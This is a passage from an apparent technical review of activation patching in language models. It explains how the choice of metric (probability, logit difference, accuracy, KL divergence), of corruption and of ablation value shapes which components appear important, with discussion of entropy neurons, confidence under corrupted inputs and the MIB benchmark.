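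If answers are sampled, two independent draws in the eight-token clean run give the same token only 79% of the time, so an experimenter who compared single samples would find a flip rate of 21% without intervening. Confidence can also fall below the clean-answer probability. In the flattened run, sampling picks one of the rivals 72% of the time, and each rival has a probability of 0.103, compared with 0.280 for the clean answer.

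Expected accuracy equals the probability the model assigns to the correct answer only when the model answers immediately, at temperature 1, with a sampler that does not cut off unlikely tokens. If the model reasons first, its chance of a correct answer is an average over all the reasoning it might write, which researchers have to estimate by sampling.

### Equal changes in a logit, unequal changes in probability

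Components of a transformer add to the residual stream, so their contributions to a logit roughly add up. Softmax turns these sums into multiplication. If R is the sum of exp(z(v)) over all tokens other than a, the odds of answer a are

P(a) / (1 − P(a)) = exp(z(a)) / R.

Adding 2 to the answer's logit, with the other logits fixed, multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, whatever they were before. The change in probability depends heavily on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this can be an increase of 1 percentage point or of 40.

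| Probability before | Probability after adding 2 to the logit | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 | 1.99 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 | 1.94 |
| 10% | 45.1% | 35.1 | 1.51 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 0.01 |

The logit difference rises by 2 in every row. For a small change in the logit, the change in probability is P(1 − P) times as large. This factor peaks at 0.25 when P is 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as P approaches 0 or 1.

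An answer's probability changes little near 0 or 1, even when its logit changes substantially. A component that adds 2 to the logit of an answer already at 99% seems to do almost nothing. Similarly, a noising experiment that subtracts 2 from the logit of an answer at 99.9% lowers its probability only to 99.3%. Near 0, a patch can restore considerable support for an answer and still leave it below 1%. An attention head that lowers the answer's logit is also easy to miss in a corrupted run, because the probability has almost no room left to fall. Log-probability solves the problem near 0, where adding 2 to the logit raises the log-probability by nearly 2, but it saturates near 1 just as probability does.

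For the same reason, the effects of several components on probability are not additive. If two components each add 2 to the logit of an answer that starts at 1%, patching one raises the answer's probability by 5.9 percentage points and patching both raises it by 34.5. If the answer starts at 90%, patching one raises it by 8.5 points and patching both raises it by only 9.8.

Correctness is more sharply nonlinear than probability, because it changes only when the correct answer's logit overtakes that of its strongest rival. Suppose that in a corrupted run the logit for "Rome" is 2.5 higher than the logit for the correct answer, "Paris", and that patching any of three attention heads adds 1 to the "Paris" logit. An experimenter who patches one head at a time and counts correct answers will see no effect from any of them. One who patches them cumulatively will see no effect from the first two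 and attribute the whole effect to the third. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of both errors and recommend continuous measures when searching for components. They consider accuracy better suited to confirming a finished explanation, where the question is whether the model can still answer correctly.

### How averages hide mixed cases

Papers usually report an average over many items, which doesn't show how each item's probability relates to its answer. Suppose the mean clean-answer probability after an ablation is 0.28. If every item resembles the flattened run above, the preservation rate is 100%. If 28% of the items have a probability near 1 and the rest are near 0, the rate is 28%. If every item has a probability of 0.28 and a rival answer has 0.6, the rate is zero.

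The inequalities do give a minimum. Items whose answer changed have a clean-answer probability of at most one half, and the others have at most one. If m is the mean clean-answer probability and f is the preservation rate, then m ≤ f + (1 − f)/2, which rearranges to

f ≥ 2m − 1.

A mean of 0.8 therefore guarantees that at least 60% of answers survived, while a mean of 0.5 or less guarantees nothing.

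Opposite changes in probability can also cancel in the mean while accuracy changes. For example, a patch might raise the correct answer's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 on half the items and lower it from 0.95 to 0.85 on the other half. If a single competing answer started at 0.55 on each item in the first half, accuracy would rise from 50% to 100%, but the mean probability of the correct answer would stay at 0.70. Plotting the correct answer's probability against that of the strongest competing answer, with one point per item, would show this, because an item's answer changes when its point crosses the diagonal.

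### Rescaling every logit

The flattened run is the clean run at a temperature of 4, which means every logit is divided by 4. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change their order, so *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, a 2026 paper on the mathematics of temperature, describes such rescaling as accuracy-preserving. No such rescaling could turn the clean run into the switched run.

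Researchers use temperature scaling to correct a model's confidence without changing its answers. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), models answered yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another. Raising the temperature on the saved logits brought Gemma-31B's confidence closer to its accuracy, which suggests that the model had been overconfident. Qwen2.5-72B changed less. Neither model's answers changed, so the method could not fix errors where the wrong answer had the higher logit.

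Rescaling can still change which items look most certain. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) points out that an item's rescaled confidence depends on its whole probability distribution. Suppose two items each have a confidence of 0.6, but the first has one alternative at 0.4 and the second has four alternatives at 0.1 each. At a temperature of 2, the first item's confidence drops to 0.55 and the second's drops to 0.38.

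A patch that only rescales the logits can also look like a partial recovery. Halving all the logits in the switched run raises the clean answer's probability from 0.261 to 0.289 and moves its logit difference from −1 to −0.5. Both values move toward the clean run, but the token ranking doesn't change, so the answer is still wrong.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in language models have an effect close to this kind of rescaling. Researchers call them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the output distribution, −Σ P(v) log P(v). Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. With natural logarithms, entropy in the eight-token example is 0.58 in the clean run, 1.99 in the flattened run and 0.75 in the switched run.

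The mechanism depends on a normalization step between the last layer and the unembedding. In GPT-2 this step is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the final vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction but still divides by a measure of the vector's size. With both methods, making the vector longer in one direction shrinks its components in all the others after normalization.

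An entropy neuron is in the last layer and adds a vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so it has little direct effect on any logit. But it makes the final vector longer, so the normalization divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. Suppose the neuron's vector is as long as the rest of the final vector and perpendicular to it. The total length grows by a factor of √2, and a logit of 4 becomes 2.83. In the eight-token clean run, the answer's probability would fall from 0.886 to 0.707 with no change in the ranking.

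In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues tested this explanation on models that are now old. They looked for neurons in the last layer with large output weights but little direct effect on the logits, and chose six in GPT-2 Small. They ablated each neuron by fixing it at its average value and measured the absolute change in loss, the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. They used 25,600 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages, and compared the six neurons with 100 randomly chosen ones.

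The experiment included two versions of each ablation, one normal and one with the divisor in the normalization step held at its original value. For the random neurons, holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference. For the entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect passed through the normalization in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% did in Pythia and Gemma.

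In a test on LLaMA2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons over 4,000 tokens and recorded the change in entropy and how often the most probable token changed. Ablating one group of neurons changed entropy substantially but rarely changed the most probable token. An experimenter who counted only changes in the most probable token would have concluded that these neurons do very little.

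One neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to work as a hedge. When a passage of 100 tokens appeared twice in a row, the model became very confident during the second copy, and the neuron became more active. Limiting its activation to its average from the first copy reduced entropy by up to 70%. On ordinary web text, limiting the neuron to its average slightly lowered the loss where the model was right and greatly raised it where the model was confidently wrong. The neuron therefore slightly lowers the probability of correct predictions but reduces the loss on mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is only a rough proxy for confidence, and that they studied next-token prediction rather than question answering.

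Later experiments support the idea that normalization plays a role. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes GPT-2 models fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. These models still had the same neurons, with the same kind of weights, but ablating those neurons barely changed the output.

In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) extended the work to models that answer questions about a supplied text. In three open models, ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer changed it very little. They also studied induction heads, attention heads that copy patterns from earlier in the prompt. On questions that the models had answered correctly with strong induction-head activity, ablating the five strongest heads made the correct answer less probable and raised entropy,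 so the heads supported the answer. But the heads also activate entropy neurons, which push entropy back up. A model can therefore copy the right answer from the text while its entropy stays high.

How often entropy neurons change an answer depends on how far the experimenter moves their activations. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether each answer came from the prompt ("Italy"), from the model's own knowledge ("France") or from neither. Setting the entropy neurons' activations to their average changed the source on 0.1% of items in Pythia-1.4B, 0.5% in Llama-3-8B and 1.0% in Phi-1.5. These effects are small, but in each model they were larger than those of at least 91% of the random neuron sets tested. Answers may have changed somewhat more often than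 this, because a switch between two answers in the "neither" group does not count as a change of source.

When Tighidet and colleagues instead set the neurons in Llama-3-8B to unusually high values, up to three standard deviations above average, the source changed on 99.5% of items. In GPT-2, setting the neurons to their most common value changed the source on 93.8% of items. The claim that these neurons do not affect the ranking therefore holds for average values but not for every ablation value, and experimenters who use extreme values cannot assume that only confidence will change.

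Entropy neurons also don't explain every difference in confidence. Chat models often differ in confidence from the base models they were trained from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in Llama and Mistral models before and after this training, and concludes that these neurons cannot account for the difference. However, this evidence comes from the weights, and a neuron with unchanged weights can still become more or less active if earlier layers change.

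## Choosing a corruption and checking what it did

In a denoising experiment, a patch can only restore what the corruption removed. If the corruption removes too little, the model still gives the clean answer and there is nothing to restore. If it damages more than the experimenter intended, a patch may raise the answer's probability merely by repairing some of the damage. A component that carries the right information may also fail to restore the answer, because a later part of the model no longer works. Replacing activations with fixed values, as in ablation, raises the same problems.

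| Corruption | What it removes | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the embeddings (initial vectors) of key tokens | Most information about those tokens | Gives later components inputs unlike any from training |
| Replacement by a comparable token | Only what differs between the two tokens | Adds evidence for a second answer |
| Zeros in place of a component's output | Everything the component contributes | Disrupts later components that depend on its usual output |
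| An average in place of a component's output | Only what varies with the input | May produce a value that no real input would |
| A blank or noisy image | Some or all of the visual information | May prompt the model to decline, or to use a route it normally ignores |

### Noise and token replacement in GPT-2

Zhang and Nanda tested whether noise and token replacement lead to the same conclusions, using GPT-2 models that have long been superseded. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they restored MLP activations at the last token of the subject's name, five neighboring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues had found their peak. With token replacement, the peak was barely visible. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement. The contrast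 remained whether they measured probability or logit difference, though the choice of metric also has effects of its own.

Zhang and Nanda looked for the reason in a simpler task. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy the name they attend to into the answer, and on clean prompts they placed 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Token replacement changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The heads then behaved as before, with the two names swapped. Adding noise to the second "John" instead reduced attention to "Mary" to 0.26, while "John" received 0.21. The heads no longer clearly favored either name, so the noise had done more than hide which name was repeated.

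This damage also changed the patching results. Another group of heads normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name. Restoring the clean outputs of those heads brought the normalized logit difference to 1.04 after token replacement, a full recovery, but only to 0.49 after noise, so an experimenter using noise would have judged them about half as important. Noise also made one first-layer head look harmful, although earlier work had found that this head helps the model detect the repeated name.

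Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, another old model, token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise where no comparable token of the same length exists.

The choice of tokens to corrupt also mattered. Corrupting the second "John" shows where the model processes the repetition, and it missed most of the name movers. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" shows where the model processes the names themselves, and it revealed all three name movers with almost every technique tried.

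Token replacement makes the corrupted prompt an ordinary one, but activations in the patched run may still be unnatural because the run combines values from two prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns of hidden pathways, parts of a network that are inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but affect the output once an intervention activates them. A patch that activates one can produce the expected answer in a way the model normally would not. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews later work and reports that researchers still disagree about how common this is for one type of patching.

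### Values for ablation

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a head's output into its average over a reference set of inputs and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a value averages 5.0 and is 5.3 on the current prompt, mean ablation changes it by 0.3 and zero ablation by 5.3, even if only the 0.3 is related to the prompt.

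Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input, while optimal ablation uses a constant trained to do as little harm as possible to the model's performance. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's average output and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's loss on the task stops improving. If the model still fails with the best constant, the experimenter has stronger evidence that the task depends on the component's input-specific output.

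The difference can be large when an experimenter ablates much of the model at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) removed 71–95% of the connections between components to test whether the remaining ones could do a task alone. When zeros replaced the removed connections' values, accuracy fell below 0.4% in every model with at least 410 million parameters. With averages, it was between 14% and 68%. The study also tested whether the remaining connections worked better on the kind of input used to select them. Under resample ablation, they had a small but significant advantage on that input in every model. The advantage disappeared with zeros and was not significant in any model with averages, so the study attributes it to the resampled values and not to real specialization.

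Even where the model keeps working, the ablation value can change which components appear important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify GPT-2 small's backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, by ablating one head at a time. The ranking score (0.5 is chance) was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with averages. The study's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored at least 0.941 with every value, so a better experimental design can make the choice of value matter less.

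### Noisy, blank and swapped images

Vision-language models turn an image into a series of vectors and process them alongside the text. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) applied random noise to all 577 image vectors in BLIP, an early vision-language model, and the measured effects depended on how strong the noise was. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) introduced a visual counterpart to token replacement that uses pairs of images differing in one concept, such as a puppy in one and a goat in the other.

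Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) show in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* how much can depend on the choice of corruption. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name the shape in a simple picture and, in every layer, replaced the activations at the text tokens of the question. When the new activations came from a run on a picture of a different shape, the model still named the shape in the input picture on all 200 items. In a second version, they gave the model an image of pure noise and patched in text activations from a run on the real picture, and the model named the right shape on all 400 items.

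The text activations therefore contain enough information to identify the shape, but the model does not rely on them when the image is usable. An experimenter who tested only the noisy image could easily conclude that the model normally takes its answer from the text tokens. Salazar and colleagues describe this route as a fallback that the corruption itself can trigger.

Black images and noisy images can also affect a model differently. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) let models answer "unknown". Qwen3-VL-32B chose it on 5% of questions when black covered three quarters of the image, on 81% when the image was three parts noise to one part picture, and almost never when there was no image. Most of the other models rarely chose "unknown" under any of these conditions.

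One safeguard is to repeat the experiment with a second corruption. *Where To Look?* (2026) did this with blur and noise from a diffusion process. The correlation between its causal and spatial measures stayed close to zero for most models, but in LLaVA-NeXT it changed from 0.042 with noise to −0.022 with blur.

### A check to run before patching

Before patching anything, the experimenter should compare the clean and corrupted runs item by item. The clean run comes first because a corruption can only remove a correct answer on items the model originally answers correctly. In *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed a test of the model's factual knowledge, so the study measured how far each patch shifted the whole output distribution instead of measuring accuracy. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) keeps only the items that its model answers correctly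 before corruption. It then corrupts a number in the input by doubling it and taking the remainder after division by 50. This rule leaves a zero unchanged, so it is worth checking that every corrupted prompt differs from the original and has a different answer.

For items that the model answers correctly in the clean run, the three measures together distinguish four outcomes of the corruption:

| Effect of the corruption | Clean-answer probability | Generated-answer confidence | Still correct? |
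|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | High | High | Yes |
| The model became unsure | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| The model lost the answer | Low | Low | No |
| The model switched to another answer | Low | High | No |

No single column separates all four outcomes. "High" and "low" are relative to the clean run. A corruption rarely affects every item the same way, so the experimenter should count how many items show each outcome instead of relying on averages. With random noise, it also makes sense to repeat the count for several draws of the noise.

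If the corruption only makes the model less sure, its answer is still right, so no patch can change it from wrong to right. The experimenter can measure probability instead, or use a stronger corruption. If the model switches to another answer, that answer is the natural one to compare with the correct answer in a logit difference. If the model loses the correct answer without settling on another, there may be no natural comparison. Noise has this drawback in general, because it does not turn "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a prompt about Rome. To compare noise with token replacement, Zhang and Nanda had to take the alternative answer from the replacement prompt.

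Small corruptions often make a model less certain without causing many new errors. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% or 10% of the words in French questions by adding typos or removing accents, and a smaller share by dropping apostrophes. At the higher level, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points across six models, while the average negative log-probability of the correct answer rose in all six. Qwen3-14B still answered one division problem correctly after the first few edits, though the probability of that answer changed. After one more edit, it answered incorrectly. A patching experiment that counted correct answers on such data would have very little accuracy to restore.

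At the other extreme, the experimenter can compare accuracy in the corrupted run with chance to see whether any useful information is left. When Salazar and colleagues replaced their simple pictures with black images, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 24–25% of four-choice questions correctly, as expected from guessing. When they did the same with one set of photographs, though, it was right 36.6% of the time, so some of the answers must have been guessable from the questions alone. A patch that restores the answer to such a question may not have carried any visual information.

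The experimenter should also read what the model generates. On questions about where a shape was in the picture, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 100% in the clean run when Salazar and colleagues compared only "top", "bottom", "left" and "right". Across the full vocabulary, its first choice was "center" on 184 of the 400 items. With a noisy image, its first choice was "now" on all 400, which suggests that the model was no longer treating the prompt as a question about position. After they patched in the clean text activations, the correct position was again the most probable of the four on every item, so the patch had restored the information needed to choose among them. But the first choice across the full vocabulary was "center" on 399 items, and the probability of the correct position had recovered by only 8% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

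The probability that the clean answer keeps after corruption also limits what patching can detect. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment with names, this probability averaged 0.13 after noise and 0.03 after token replacement. It was 0.0005 when they replaced all three names with unrelated ones. A probability that low can barely fall further, so an experimenter who measures it will miss components that work against the answer.

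### Whether confidence warns of lost information

Recent studies of corrupted inputs give mixed results on whether confidence falls when a corruption removes the information behind an answer. If it reliably did, an experimenter could skip most of this check.

In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) gave models the same subject, such as a barking dog, in video, audio and text, and asked a general-knowledge question about it. The five options were the right answer, three answers that would be right for other subjects, and an option to abstain. They then replaced some of the three channels with material about other subjects. With two channels replaced, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, but its mean confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%.

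Much of that loss came from abstaining. Gemini abstained on 1.2% of the original items and 20.0% of those with two replaced channels, though human annotators thought abstention was right for only 1.2% of the latter. Wrong answers about the subject so rose from roughly 2% to 10%. A confident abstention also counts as a confident mistake. The score was also so close to its ceiling that percentages understate the change. The average probability left for everything else rose fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%.

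Confidence fell further in other models, such as VITA-1.5, where it went from 93.1% to 81.0% as accuracy fell from 87.1% to 56.6%. When the models reasoned in writing first, six of the eight with token-level data stayed at or near 100% confidence no matter how many channels Al Nazi and colleagues replaced, probably because their reasoning had already reached an option before they wrote the answer letter.

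In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) studied diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of hidden tokens and first reveal the ones they are most certain of. When they swapped letters in 400 grade-school math problems, the accuracy of the diffusion model LLaDA-8B fell from 56.0% to 37.3%, and its mean confidence fell from 0.988 to 0.982. In a further test with such problems, its confidence averaged 0.983 on wrong answers and 0.986 on right ones. LLaMA-3-8B, an autoregressive model (one that writes from left to right), averaged 0.887 on wrong answers and 0.901 on right ones.

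Confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better for LLaMA, the autoregressive model, than for LLaDA. With swapped letters, LLaMA's ranking score was 0.628 and LLaDA's was 0.575, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without swapped letters, the scores were 0.741 and 0.666, so the typos lowered LLaMA's score slightly more. The models differed most in the scale of their confidence. LLaDA's confidence was above 0.95 on 99.2% of its errors, compared with 2.2% for LLaMA, but temperature scaling reduced LLaDA's figure to 0.4% without changing how its answers ranked by confidence. The two confidence scores also measure different things. LLaDA's score averages the probabilities recorded as the model revealed each token, and the model reveals a token when its confidence in that token is higher than in the others still hidden.

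Confidence was a clearer sign of lost accuracy in *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026). *Caliper* took yes-or-no questions about cause and effect and replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders, leaving the numbers and the logic in place. For all five models analyzed, on questions about the effect of an intervention, confidence fell two to five times as much when a correct answer became wrong as when it stayed correct. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average drop was 0.135 when the answer became wrong and 0.025 when it stayed correct. On one question, the model went from "no" with a confidence of 0.995 to "yes" with 0.527.

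The design of the test probably explains part of the contrast with Gemini. Yu and Zhou removed familiar words without supplying evidence for the opposite answer, whereas Al Nazi and colleagues added material that pointed to other answers, which can make a model confident in one of them. Yu and Zhou also rescaled the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to one, so a model whose answer only just flips must end up with a confidence near 0.5. In the example above, "no" still had a probability of 0.473. Replacing the words also sometimes produced ungrammatical questions, such as "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?", which alone might make a model less sure of its answer.

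Whether probability tracks correctness also depends on the model and the type of corruption. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) degraded photographs in six realistic ways and found that token probability separated right from wrong answers with ranking scores of up to 0.99. But under severe underexposure, accuracy collapsed in both models it tested and token probability did not respond. A corruption can also raise confidence. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), the medical model MedGemma's stated confidence in its chosen answer rose from 57 with a real mammogram to 95 with a blank image or no image, while its confidence in the correct label fell to 10 or less.

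A corruption can change an answer even when the model was highly confident in it in the clean run. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) searched for typos that would change a model's decisions. The decisions that changed had a median probability of 0.9999 before the typos. A deliberate search finds weak points that random typos would usually miss, so this result doesn't show how often random typos would change such confident decisions.

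All these studies of confidence alter the input, which then changes the model's internal states. Intervening inside the model can also change confidence directly. For example, ablating entropy neurons can change confidence without changing the answer. A confidence score that responds well to blurred photographs or missing words may therefore respond quite differently to an ablated head.

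## Locating components by patching: how the result depends on the measure

A patching experiment produces one number for each layer, head or token position, and the experimenter looks for large values. Where the large values appear can depend on the measure, even when the runs stay the same. Zhang and Nanda showed this in 2023 on GPT-2 models that are now obsolete. Most later studies described here chose one main measure in advance, but one scored the same patches in two ways.

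### Probability and logit difference in GPT-2

Meng and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls a fact mainly at the last token of the subject's name. To test this, Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at every token of the prompt, five neighboring layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided that total by the sum for the middle subject tokens.

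| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last token has by far the largest effect when the measure is probability, but only a slightly larger effect than the other tokens when the measure is logit difference. With noise, the middle tokens have a larger effect than the last one when the measure is logit difference. The evidence that the last token has a special role therefore depends heavily on the measure.

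The shape of softmax probably explains part of the gap. When an answer starts out unlikely, doubling a patch's effect on the logit can far more than double its effect on probability, so a map based on probability exaggerates the strongest effects.

The same study also shows how easily the two measures can be confused. The main text gives 49.0% as GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the factual prompts, but the appendix gives it as the average probability of the correct token. The appendix is probably right, because it lists the number next to an average logit difference and reports the same two measures for two other models. If so, we cannot tell from the 49.0% how many of the model's clean answers were wrong.

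Probability is even less suitable for detecting heads that work against the correct answer, because the probability of an already unlikely answer cannot fall much further. GPT-2 small has two such heads, called negative name movers, in the indirect-object task (the earlier example, where the model should complete a sentence about John and Mary with "Mary"). After token replacement, the average probability of "Mary" is only 0.03, so restoring one of these heads can lower that average by at most 0.03.

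Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads, which put the lower cutoff for probability at −0.027. One of the negative heads had an effect of −0.022, so it was not detected, even though patching it removed roughly three quarters of the remaining probability of "Mary". Unlike probability, the logit difference has no lower limit, and it detected both negative heads. It still detected both when Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, but the probability measure detected neither, because "Mary" then had almost no probability to lose.

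Probability can also miss positive heads. In another version of the experiment, Zhang and Nanda replaced only the first "John" and "Mary" with random names. The logit difference detected all three name movers and both negative heads. Probability detected only one head, a name mover. KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution is from that of the clean run, detected the three name movers but neither negative head.

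Two other tasks gave similar results. For prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 45, earlier work had identified four heads that token replacement could confirm. The logit difference found all four and one more, while probability found three. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the logit difference found seven combinations of head and position, while probability found only the two that were strongest on nearly every measure. Probability thus tends to find fewer components. The extra heads found by the logit difference need separate evidence, because a lower detection threshold also produces more false positives.

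Dividing by a small probability makes a map even sharper. An earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J used a score that includes the increase in the correct answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. An increase from 0.001 to 0.011 then counts as 10, while an increase from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as 1. With token replacement, this score gives a very sharp peak, which Zhang and Nanda reproduced and attributed to the small denominator.

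### The case for the logit difference and its main weakness

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because it is roughly the sum of the components' contributions. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore scores 1 whatever the other components contribute.

Subtracting one candidate's logit from the other's also cancels any effect that the two share. For example, the logit difference is unchanged by a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head helps explain why the model answers with a name, but not why it picks "Mary" over "John". The logit difference therefore suits experiments on the choice between names, but an experimenter who wants to know why the model produces a name at all needs a different measure, such as the probability of "Mary".

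The main weakness of the logit difference is that damaging the model can raise it. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that indiscriminately disrupts the model pushes the output toward a uniform distribution, which lowers the leading answer's probability most. In the Eiffel Tower example, the corrupted run gives "Rome" 80% and "Paris" 5%, and the clean run reverses these numbers. Suppose a damaging patch leaves "Rome" with 8% and "Paris" with 2%, and scatters the rest over the vocabulary. The logit difference rises from −2.77 to −1.39, a quarter of the way to the clean value of 2.77, so an experimenter would report that the patch restored 25% of the effect even though "Paris" became less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately.

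The choice of measure matters less when the experimenter has finished searching for components and wants to confirm the result. To do this, the experimenter corrupts everything outside a proposed set of components at once. If the set is complete, the model should still give its normal answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda expect all the measures to agree. They consider accuracy suitable for this stage.

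Negative components complicate the confirmatory test. A set that includes half of the components supporting an answer and none of those opposing it can match or exceed the full model's score. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. KL divergence penalizes any departure from the full model's output, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

Later work on larger models has mostly applied this advice rather than tested it. Datta and colleagues used the logit difference when patching models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on a letter-counting task. They argue that probability is a noisy measure of restoration because it falls so quickly once a token drops out of the top predictions. They did not repeat the analysis with probability to see how much the map would change. Their map for Qwen2.5-3B includes a negative head in the final layer, with a restoration score of about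 −10% to −15%, so components of this kind also occur outside GPT-2.

The averaging method also affects the size of such scores. Datta and colleagues weight each score by its absolute value so that many near-zero scores don't hide a few strong ones. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 then average 0.82 instead of 0.5. This helps in finding strong effects but overstates how much a component typically contributes.

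### Graded scores and matched answers in *MIB*

The benchmark *MIB* has two tracks that score results differently. Its models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and its tasks include indirect-object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

The first track tests methods for finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and the connections between them that is supposed to carry out a task. To test one, *MIB* replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a second input that has a different answer, and measures the logit difference m between the two answers. The circuit's faithfulness is

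f = (m of the circuit − m with everything replaced) / (m of the full model − m with everything replaced).

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and −4 with every component replaced. A circuit with a logit difference of 3 has a faithfulness of 7/8, or 0.875. A circuit with a logit difference of 6 has a faithfulness of 1.25, so it favors the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, perhaps because it leaves out negative components.

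*MIB* handles such cases with two summary scores, computed over circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve, so a faithfulness of 1.25 improves the score. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so a faithfulness of 1.25 counts as an error of 0.25. An experimenter who wants to find what helps the model perform well should use the performance ratio, and one who wants to explain everything the model does, including what hurts its performance, should use the distance.

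Both scores are graded comparisons of two logits. They do not show whether the circuit produces the right answer or whether another token has a higher logit than either candidate. *MIB* uses the logit difference on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, so its results do not test that choice.

*MIB* tests whether patching one connection at a time leads to good circuits, and the answer varies by model. On the indirect-object task, where a distance of 0 is best, exact patching of each connection scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. A faster method that approximates patching with gradients scored 0.03 in both. *MIB* suggests two reasons for the poor Qwen result: the exact method ran on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together.

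The second track tests whether a method has found where a model stores a variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The experimenter writes a simple algorithm the model might be following, changes the variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding patch in the model, and checks whether the two outputs match. For "17 + 25", the algorithm carries a 1 and gives 42. If the experimenter patches in the carry from "30 + 47", which is 0, the algorithm gives 32. The patch succeeds only if the model also answers 32.

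This score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the algorithm's. A patch that makes 32 almost as probable as the model's top answer therefore gets no credit. The score also differs from ordinary accuracy, because the answer that counts as a success is often wrong for the question in the prompt. Only the indirect-object task is scored differently in this track. Its algorithm predicts a logit difference, and *MIB* uses a graded score, the squared error between the predicted and actual values.

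The rate of matched answers should be compared with the rate for a patch that does nothing. In one of the tasks in this track, the model has to give a city's country, continent or language. Half the questions are about the patched attribute. The other half are about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. A patch that does nothing would therefore match the expected answer on about half the items. The best method averaged 57% across layers for the country variable in Gemma-2 2B, only about 7 percentage points above that baseline.

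### Patching between what an image shows and what a model expects

Vision-language models offer another way to study where an answer comes from, because a picture can contradict what the model has learned. A model shown a blue banana and asked for its color may answer "blue", as in the picture, or "yellow", the usual color of bananas. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, patched nine such models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 100 pictures for each. They saved activations from a run on the ordinary yellow banana and inserted them at one layer of the run on the blue banana.

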